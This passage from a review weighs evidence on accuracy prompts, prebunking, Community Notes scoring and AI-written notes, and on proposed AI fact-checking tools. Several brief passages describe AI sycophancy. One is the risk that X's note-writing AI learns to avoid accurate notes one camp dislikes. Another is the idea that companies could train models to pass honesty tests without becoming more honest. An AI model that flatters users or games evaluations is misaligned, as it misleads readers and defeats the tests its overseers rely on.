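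This is a proposal based on Mercier and Sperber's theory, and de Jong and colleagues haven't tested it. The flattery is the riskiest part, because it could make people surer of their views, as it did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. A group can't benefit from its members' one-sided arguments if none of them will accept a better one. A useful experiment would give questions with known answers to groups that prepared with the flattery and groups that prepared without it, then compare how often each kind got them right.

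## Measured effects of prompts, training and crowd-written notes

Nobody has tested the AI preparation that de Jong and colleagues propose. But platforms and researchers have already reached millions of social media users with three other kinds of tool: reminders to think about accuracy, training in how to spot manipulation, and notes that other users write under misleading posts.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

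Accuracy prompts are meant for people who share claims they would recognise as false if they stopped to think. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that such sharing is common. They showed 36 headlines to about 1,000 Americans, asking some people which headlines were accurate and the others which they would consider sharing. People judged true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only 6 points more likely to consider sharing them. Headlines that suited their politics had a 10-point advantage over those that didn't when people judged accuracy, and a 19-point advantage when they considered sharing. Only 16% of the Republicans asked about accuracy believed a false headline about the arrest of more than 500 migrants with suicide vests, but 51% of those asked about sharing would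 consider sharing it.

When the researchers asked how important it was to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important", which suggests that these people don't simply care more about their party than about the truth. Pennycook and colleagues think people mean this answer, but that social media distracts them with other things, such as pleasing their followers. If so, a reminder about accuracy should make them more selective about what they share, though it shouldn't affect anyone who knowingly shares falsehoods.

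Researchers asked some people to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline before saying which of 24 other headlines they would share. They were told the rating was for another study. In two experiments with about 1,500 people, this lowered their willingness to share false headlines by 5 to 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but did not affect their willingness to share true ones. In another experiment, rating a headline for humor made no such difference.

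In a further experiment, some people judged the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that inattention explained 51% of the willingness to share false headlines, mistaken belief explained 33%, and the remaining 16% came from people who would share a headline they considered false. The figure for inattention may be too high, because people who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they had been thinking about accuracy all along.

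Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included unpublished experiments, which avoided the usual problem of failed ones being left out. Prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10%, from 34 to 31 on the same scale, and didn't significantly change it for true ones. The paper also reports a 72% improvement in discernment, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines, but that gap was only about 5 points to begin with and grew by about 4.

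In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, an independent group (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated an earlier experiment on COVID-19 headlines with 701 people and found no effect. After they added another 882 people, they found a small effect (p = .017). They hadn't corrected the p-value for testing the data twice, which makes a false positive more likely.

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two field trials that measured what people actually shared. In one, with 33 million users, Meta's researchers replaced some ordinary Facebook adverts with accuracy prompts. Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the prompt reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. The prompts had no detectable effect over the full three weeks, in which users saw about three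 of them.

The Twitter trial used about three prompts a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 videos so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. Users who had recently shared dubious content posted 3.7% less of it. Only about 60% of these users had seen any of the prompts, so Lin and Pennycook estimate a reduction of 6.3% among those who had. The effect didn't weaken during the campaign. But in a separate experiment with less active users who hadn't recently shared such content, the prompts had no significant effect.

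Prompts are cheap and don't require anyone to decide which posts are false, but they depend on abilities people already have. In the pooled experiments, prompts worked better on more reflective people, and a prompt can't help someone who stops to think about a false headline and concludes that it is true.

### Training people to spot manipulation

Training is supposed to help with that problem. The most studied kind is inoculation, or prebunking, which is modeled on vaccination. People receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them, then a weak example of a manipulative technique with an explanation of what is wrong with it. In the online game *Bad News*, for instance, players pose as producers of fake news and use such techniques to try to win followers.

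*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds. Each explained one manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or the false dilemma, using harmless examples, some from cartoons. Participants then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. Those who had seen the video recognised the technique better than those who had watched an unrelated one, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They were also better at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, but by only 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations.

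Roozenbeek and colleagues then showed two of the videos as adverts on YouTube and asked some viewers one question within a day. Viewers recognised the technique more often than people who hadn't seen the advert, but the difference was at most 4.5 percentage points, just short of the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would interest them.

The manipulative posts in these experiments didn't have to be false, so recognising manipulation is different from recognising falsehood. A person who has learned to distrust emotional language may also reject true stories that use it.

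Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that this kind of general distrust explains the success of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They reanalysed five earlier studies in which people had rated true and false news on a scale. They treated each point on the scale in turn as the boundary between "true" and "false", calculated the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each, and plotted the two rates against each other to form a curve. A person who only becomes more suspicious moves along the same curve, whereas a person who gets better at telling true from false moves to a higher one. When the true and false items were comparable, players mostly moved along the same curve, meaning they had become more likely to call any item false.

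Whether extra suspicion does harm depends on how much of what people read is false. Ruth, the invented Democrat, accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. Suppose a game raises her acceptance threshold by 0.3, and she then accepts 59% of true headlines and 20% of false ones. In an experiment where half the headlines are false, she makes about as many mistakes as before. But if only 5% of the headlines in her feed are false, then for every 100 headlines she accepts about 0.5 fewer false ones and rejects more than 10 additional true ones.

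The developers replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling true items from false ones without making them more suspicious overall. The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive, but notes that all the data came from the developers' own research group. If their false items shared unrealistic giveaways, training people to notice these would look like a success in every experiment. He also describes a 2024 study in which Hoes and colleagues collected their own data and found that people became more suspicious but no better at telling true items from false ones.

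*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people, supports the critics. Inoculation and media literacy lessons made people less willing to judge claims true, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people to be accurate made them better at telling true from false without changing their threshold for judging a claim true, so some of their mistakes must have come from lack of effort.

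The choice of test items could explain much of this disagreement. A lesson about emotional language will raise truth sensitivity if the false items use emotional language and the true ones are dry, but if both are equally emotional, it can only make people doubt both. It would therefore be more useful to know how well these techniques help people tell false from true in the news they actually see, which the pooled results don't show.

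Newer trials have also given mixed results. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports a 2025 campaign that showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 young Instagram users in Britain. In a poll afterwards, 60% of the trained group correctly called a headline manipulative, compared with 38% of a control group. The gap was just as large five months later. However, the poll tested only one headline, which was manipulative, so someone who now called everything manipulative would have passed. The trained group also included only people who had watched at least half the video, and fewer than 1% of them answered the poll, so the respondents may have been more interested in the subject from the start.

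The evidence on behaviour is weaker. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports on two advertising campaigns on Twitter (now X) that targeted 967,640 users with either an inoculation video or an unrelated one. The inoculation video made no meaningful difference to what people posted or shared. The platform's imprecise targeting probably obscured who had seen which video, so this isn't good evidence that the training fails. The researchers also found that they could get statistically significant results in opposite directions by measuring behaviour over one hour, six hours or a day. The Facebook results call for caution too, because the prompts had an effect over an hour but not over three weeks.

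### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes instead supplies evidence about a particular post. It began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a source, under posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. People may keep false beliefs because they never see the contrary evidence or because they don't trust whoever presents it, and the system addresses both problems. Surveys had found that about 70% of Republicans expected professional fact-checkers to favour one side.

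A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the program that Twitter adopted to prevent this. It tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept is how generous a particular rater is. The two factors represent viewpoint. The program infers each rater's position from which notes they liked, without being told who is on the left or right, and these positions closely match political ideology. The predicted rating goes up when the rater's and note's factors have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the note's appeal beyond what the other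 terms explain, and it alone decides whether the note appears.

In the 2022 version, the program worked like this:

1. It left out raters with fewer than 10 ratings and notes with fewer than 5.
2. It found the values of μ, the intercepts and the factors that best predicted the remaining ratings.
3. It provisionally labelled a note helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40, and not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Anything in between needed more ratings.
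4. It removed raters whose early ratings had matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes.
5. It repeated the calculation with the remaining raters and showed the notes that were still labelled helpful.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. All are equally generous, with rater intercepts of 0, and μ is 0.30. They rate two notes.

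| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 76 of 80 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 1 of 20 (5%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All raters who found it helpful | 77% | 75% |
| Note factor | −0.45 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

Note A would win a vote, but its intercept is only 0.20 because its factor of −0.45 accounts for why the left liked it (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.95) and the right didn't (0.30 + 0.20 − 0.45 = 0.05). Note B's ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so its intercept is the full amount by which they exceed μ.

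A note that only one camp has rated is harder to judge. If 20 left-leaning raters all find a note helpful and nobody on the right has rated it, the program could attribute their ratings, which are 0.70 above μ, to the note's quality or to the raters' politics. To keep its estimates small, the program penalises the square of an intercept five times as heavily as the square of a factor. The penalty is therefore smallest when one-sixth of the 0.70, about 0.12, goes to the note's intercept and the rest to politics. The note stays hidden until some people on the right also find it helpful.

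Ruth could therefore be a useful rater despite her myside bias. Her preference for notes that help Democrats would show up in her rater factor, and the program would allow for it. The program can't correct a mistake that both camps make. Because it measures agreement across the divide, it could show a false note that everyone finds plausible or hide an accurate one that half the country resents. At least on vaccines, it doesn't seem to show many false notes. Medical professionals judged 98% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they examined to be accurate, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026).

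### What notes do to belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, showed users misleading tweets with or without a note. People who saw a note that the program had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim. In an earlier survey the figure was 41%, but the researchers had used that survey to choose the program, which tends to inflate the chosen program's result.

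Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans, but the notes' effect on belief didn't differ significantly between the parties. Similarly, in the death penalty experiments, people who complained about unwelcome evidence still moved towards it. The notes had no significant effect when people were asked whether the tweet itself was accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

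In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, users who could see notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts that had them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies that found larger effects. In one, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and the other put the reduction in spread at 62%. People also become more likely to delete their posts once they have a note.

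But most notes appear too late or not at all. *Needs More Ratings* cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. If a note cuts the remaining 20% of engagement by 46%, the post's total engagement falls by about 9%. Averaged over all posts with a proposed note, the reduction is less than 1%. This assumes that posts with and without a visible note are equally popular, which probably understates the notes' effect. Consistent with this estimate, the gradual introduction of Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misinformation only slightly.

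Notes stay hidden partly because they need agreement among raters to appear. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones. But many notes stay hidden just because too few people rate them. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than the 10 ratings a note effectively needs to appear.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes. Human volunteers still rate them, and the same program selects which ones appear. Outsiders can run an AI writer too, but it must first produce 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks, such as a check that nearly all the links work.

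For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because they usually came after the human ones, since X at that time gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the scoring program keeps a note's intercept small when it has few ratings, which lowers its score. When Li and Bakker counted only the raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

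Left-leaning and neutral raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 100, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. This could mean that the AI's notes had a political slant, or that the AI more often wrote about posts the right agreed with.

Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that X's own AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that appeared. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. People still matter as authors, because only they proposed notes on 30% of the posts with a visible note. Where X's writer and someone else both proposed a note, X's writer was first 60% of the time. That should reduce the delay, but the 80% figure comes from older research, and it isn't clear how far it has fallen.

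X trained this AI writer on past ratings to produce notes people find helpful. It also withdraws notes that start to collect bad ratings. Chatbots become sycophantic in a similar way, by learning to produce answers that people like. Flattery is harder when both political camps have to approve, but the AI could still learn to avoid accurate notes that one camp would reject. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and views, none of which can show whether the AI's notes are more accurate than those people write.

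Since February 2026, X's model Grok has drafted some notes that volunteers then improve through ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

### Which part of judgement each tool changes

*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats low truth sensitivity, a low acceptance threshold and myside bias as separate reasons for believing falsehoods. A tool that fixes one may do nothing about the others.

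| | Truth sensitivity | Acceptance threshold | Myside bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | No detectable change | No detectable change | Little evidence |
| Inoculation | Improved in the developers' analysis, not in independent ones | Unchanged in the developers' analysis, stricter in independent ones | Little evidence |
| Community Notes | Probably improved for posts with a note | Unknown | Unchanged as far as anyone knows, but the ranking allows for raters' bias |

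Accuracy prompts aim to change what people share, not what they believe, so finding no effect on belief doesn't mean they failed. They may still make other people less likely to believe a false claim, because those people see it repeated less often when fewer users share it.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether these tools reduce myside bias. Researchers often report that a tool works equally well on Democrats and Republicans, but that doesn't mean it makes either group less partisan. If a lesson made a Democrat and a Republican equally suspicious of all headlines, each would still more readily believe those that favored their own side. The best sign of progress is that, in the original accuracy experiments, the prompt improved sharing decisions more for headlines that suited people's politics than for those that didn't.

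Even the entry for notes and truth sensitivity is partly a guess. Every tweet in the survey by Wojcik and colleagues was potentially misleading, so a reader who distrusted any post with a note would have looked the same as one who had learned something. Readers did become more likely to agree with what the notes said, which suggests that they took in the information. A stricter test would also put misleading notes under accurate posts, to see whether readers could tell when the note was wrong.

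## Designing tools for collective belief around these limits

Accuracy prompts, inoculation and Community Notes all began before language models could check facts cheaply. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five tools that would use AI to do far more checking than people have time for. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with how society handles advanced AI, hopes others will build these tools.

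### Five proposals

One proposal is to extend Community Notes to the whole web. Someone reading a doubtful claim on any page would see a small card with context and sources. AI systems would write the cards, and another AI model would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find each one helpful, so that cards could appear before anyone had rated them. Readers' ratings would then be used to check the predictions. Forethought guesses that covering a tweet-length post would take about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) and cost $0.01 to $0.10. Even at $0.10, a post with 10,000 readers would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader.

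Rhetoric highlighting would catch subtler problems. The software would split a text into claims, look up the works it cites, and underline things like loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support the claim. Writers could also run it on their own drafts. It would cost much more than notes, because it might need five AI calls for every sentence. An hour's reading, at 30 pages of 20 sentences each, would use 3 million tokens. Forethought estimates this would cost at least $1, and possibly hundreds of dollars with the best models, so highlighting would mainly suit texts that are important or widely read.

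Reliability tracking would show how often a public figure had been right. An AI system would collect the person's past statements and check whether factual claims matched primary sources, predictions came true and promises were kept. The resulting record could help a reader who only half-trusts a source. Compiling one person's record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

Forethought also wants public tests of "epistemic virtue" in AI systems. In a flip test, researchers ask a model the same question twice and change only which answer would please the user, or which company would benefit. If the answer changes, the model is sycophantic or biased. Other tests would check whether claims a model rates as 80% likely are true about 80% of the time.

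Provenance tracing would let a reader tap a claim and follow the citations back to the original data, with a reliability score for each link. It could reveal that two articles rely on the same study, or that several sources only cite each other. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that AI errors could accumulate along the chain. If a model judges each link correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it judges all five links in a five-link chain correctly only 77% of the time.

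Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what speakers do. If lies are easy to spot and make the liar look bad, people should lie less, which would help even those who never use the tools. But this only works if audiences care. The people who learned that Donald Trump was wrong about crime didn't think any less of him, so a poor track record may do little harm to a politician's standing among supporters. It might matter more to a company whose investors lose money when its claims turn out to be false.

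### Matching tools to failures

The table matches each proposal to a failure it could address. It also includes broader search results, which Forethought doesn't propose but Leung and Urminsky tested.

| Tool | Failure it could address | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Notes approved across political camps | Distrust of fact-checkers, or never seeing the correction | Tested on X with human raters; inference for the rest of the web |
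| Rhetoric highlighting | Not noticing that language is empty or manipulative | Mostly inference; one trial found no lasting benefit |
| Track records of speakers | Trusting unreliable sources or distrusting reliable ones | Inference; ratings of news sites had no average effect |
| Tests of AI systems | Sycophantic answers that confirm a mistake | Inference |
| Provenance tracing | Counting one source several times | Inference |
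| Broader search results | One-sided search | Tested; beliefs changed, but not necessarily for the better |

None of these tools clearly addresses motivated reasoning, not even notes approved across camps.

Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested a form of rhetoric highlighting on 506 people. Some read a news article with a browser extension that used GPT-4o to highlight propaganda techniques and provide explanations, background information or both. They scored higher on a measure of critical thinking than people who read without the extension. But when they read another article without it, they did no better than people who had never used it, either then or a week later. They also felt more aware of propaganda without being any better at identifying it. Even the initial gain is uncertain, because people using the extension read a different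 article from the comparison groups.

Detection is another weak point. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques that scored about 42 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of techniques it finds. If those two shares were equal, nearly six in ten of its flags would be wrong. Newer language models may do better, but it isn't clear that better detection would improve people's beliefs. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes an extension that looks for wording that exploits cognitive biases, lists studies of the extension's effect on beliefs as future work.

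Provenance tracing could also backfire if it leads readers to more bad sources. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who search online to check a false article can end up believing it more.

### One false claim and two readers

Suppose a post says that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility by disturbing "the energetic harmony of the cell". The claim is false and the phrase means nothing. Maya has no strong opinion about vaccines, but she finds sentences like this profound. Tom thinks the phrase is silly, but he readily believes bad news about the vaccines, which he and his friends oppose.

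In Hubeny and colleagues' vaccine study, people like Maya were worse at telling true claims from false ones but no more biased. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) also found that receptivity was associated with lower truth sensitivity among 634 people in Chile, mostly students. Maya's and Tom's scores in the next table are invented, except for Tom's truth sensitivity, which is about the average in the vaccine study.

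| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Acceptance threshold (c), claims against the vaccines | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Acceptance threshold (c), claims in favour | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| False claims against the vaccines believed | 50% | 50% |
| True claims in favour believed | 66% | 34% |

They believe the same number of falsehoods about the vaccines' dangers, but for different reasons. A rhetoric highlighter could underline "energetic harmony" and explain that it has no clear meaning. If this kind of help raised Maya's d′ by 0.5, she would believe 40% of the false claims against the vaccines instead of 50%, and 74% of the true claims for them instead of 66%.

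Hubeny and colleagues expect that a tool for raising truth sensitivity wouldn't help people whose problem is myside bias. This doesn't follow from the formulas. If Tom's d′ also rose by 0.5, his belief in false claims against the vaccines would fall to 40% as well. But the highlighter probably wouldn't raise his d′, because he already knows the phrase is empty and believes the claim for other reasons. If the tool keeps flagging posts he agrees with, he may also conclude that it is biased and ignore it.

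A note that other opponents of the vaccines had rated as helpful would be more likely to persuade Tom. AI could plausibly write such a note, since Li and Bakker found that raters preferred AI notes to human ones by an especially wide margin on posts about health. However, the preference was weaker among raters nearer the political extremes, where people like Tom are more likely to be.

Tom also rejects about two-thirds of the true claims in favour of the vaccines, and Community Notes can't help him with those. Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X's rules don't allow the note to appear under the post. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts that users had asked X's chatbot Grok to verify. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51% true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, none of which X could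 display.

Grok's verdicts are only a rough guide to the truth. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which an earlier version of Grok matched a professional fact-checker 58% of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59% of the time. Still, if roughly half of the doubted posts are true, a system that can only label posts "misleading" leaves much of the problem unaddressed.

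The predictions about Maya and Tom are inferences from correlations, and the one about Maya could easily be wrong. The exercise that made people less impressed by New Age nonsense didn't change how they judged fake news, so Maya might learn that the phrase is empty and still believe that the vaccines cause infertility. Hubeny and colleagues found no link between myside bias and how strongly people identified with others who shared their views, so Tom's loyalty to his group doesn't prove that he is biased, and his bias would have to be measured directly.

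### Reaching the people who need them

Forethought acknowledges that these tools are most valuable if they reach many people, and that most people won't care enough to look for them. Those who need help most may be the least interested, since people who are bad at spotting nonsense often think they are good at it. In a study of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), an extension that highlights fallacies, the 18 participants paid closer attention to what they read, but some disliked the extension because it didn't fit their goals or how they liked to think.

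Forethought hopes someone could sell a "guardian angel" that protects people from manipulation, much as companies sell antivirus software. Failing that, social media sites and browsers could build the tools in, or experts could use them on everyone's behalf, as meteorologists use satellite data to improve the forecasts everyone gets. Building the tools in seems the most promising route because people wouldn't have to realise that they need protection.

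But giving people a tool may not be enough to change what they read or believe. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) randomly gave some Americans an incentive to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that marks news sites as reliable or unreliable using journalists' ratings. Over the next three to four weeks, this had no detectable effect on the quality of the news people read. It also didn't change their belief in six false and four true statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. With 3,337 people in the final survey, the study was large enough to rule out even small average effects.

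Most people had little to gain, because more than 65% of those whose browsing the researchers tracked hadn't visited an unreliable news site in the weeks before. Among the tenth with the worst news diets, the average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while the extension worked and by 8.6% in the two weeks after it stopped. Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. If the result is right, a tool with an average effect close to zero could still be worthwhile, but only if it reached that tenth.

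### Attacks, imitations and gaming

Unreliable sources have an incentive to call a rating tool biased, and perhaps to launch a rival that rates them more favorably. Forethought's main answer is to publish the method and let anyone audit the ratings, which might also help against lawsuits. Open audits would help journalists and researchers, but Tom is unlikely to audit the ratings himself. He will probably ask people he trusts, who may be the same people attacking the tool.

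Users may already be dividing along party lines. Wack and Warren cite research finding that people who asked Grok to check posts leaned Republican, while those who asked its competitor Perplexity leaned Democratic. Requiring approval from people across camps is a better defence than transparency alone, because Tom can see that people who share his views helped choose the notes, but he can still switch to a rival that always agrees with him.

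People will also try to game the ratings. A commentator who makes 99 safe statements and one reckless false one would have a 99% accuracy record. Forethought suggests also scoring how interesting people's claims are and tracking who deletes old statements. When a claim is vague, the tool could average over its plausible meanings. AI companies could train their models to do well on a known test without making them more honest, so Forethought would sometimes change the tests. These ideas are sensible, but Forethought calls several of them its "best guess", and none has been tested against people with a strong incentive to cheat.

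### When everyone trusts the same tool

Even an accurate tool would give many false warnings, because most of what people read is true. Suppose 5 of every 100 claims are false, and a tool flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Out of every 100 claims, it would flag an average of 4.5 false ones and 4.75 true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits of the interventions they tested on social media content disappeared when the interventions made errors.

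A tool that everyone trusts could also do harm by leading them all to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 people each have a 30% chance of misjudging a claim, independently of each other, the majority will almost certainly be right. If they all defer to a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, each person makes fewer mistakes, but the majority is wrong whenever the tool is, and nobody is left to notice. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) also warns that feedback loops between people and AI systems can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

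Forethought proposes letting people object to individual links in a chain of citations and marking some subjects as controversial. It also suggests letting users choose which sources a tool trusts, but this could undo much of the benefit. Tom would choose sources that oppose the vaccines, and the tool would then confirm what he already thinks. A better safeguard is for different groups to build several tools independently, as long as the tools don't all rely on the same AI model or database. Forethought says that AI could make the situation much worse, but it left those risks for a later article.

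### How to run a trial

A trial should measure truth sensitivity, the acceptance threshold and myside bias separately. *Rethinking Misinformation Interventions* recommends judging tools by how well people distinguish true claims from false ones, but a tool could improve that without reducing people's myside bias. To measure the bias, researchers need to ask about people's views beforehand and include both true and false claims that favour each side. Puebla and colleagues did neither, so they couldn't calculate the bias.

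The claims used in a trial also have to be hard enough that people often misjudge them. Participants in Puebla and colleagues' study accepted about 91% of true headlines and only 9% of false ones, which would leave a tool little room to help. A trial also needs many participants, because myside bias varies widely between people. Its standard deviation was 0.70 in Hubeny and colleagues' political study. With that much variation, a simple comparison after treatment would need around 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 0.1, about 15% of the average bias.

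A trial of a tool also has to include true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found that common interventions made people more suspicious of true claims as well as false ones, in experiments on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The proportion of true claims matters too, because some of this suspicion may arise from researchers showing people more false claims than true ones, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

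Researchers should test people again several weeks later, with and without the tool, and include a control group at every stage. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with 2,666 German adults, some of whom learned to check either a source or a claim online. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, including the control group, and the trained groups no longer had a clear advantage. Without the control group, the improvement would have looked like a lasting effect of the training.

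Trials should recruit people who didn't seek out the tool. Aslett and colleagues' trial is a good model, because they drew a broad sample of Americans and compared everyone who was offered the incentive with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they installed the extension. Researchers also need to know who saw the tool. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports on Twitter campaigns that reached only about 7.5% of the targeted users. If a video reduced false posts by 10% among those who saw it, the average reduction across all targeted users would be 0.75%.

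Researchers should compare tools by testing them on the same claims, as *Combating misinformation* did with nine interventions and 33,233 Americans. They should also have each tool give some wrong answers to see whether people notice, and correct those answers before participants leave.

Trials on readers can't test Forethought's main hope, which is that speakers would become more honest. Researchers would have to randomise the speakers instead. They could publish the track records of a random half of a legislature's members, keep the rest private, and compare the accuracy of the two groups' statements over the following year.
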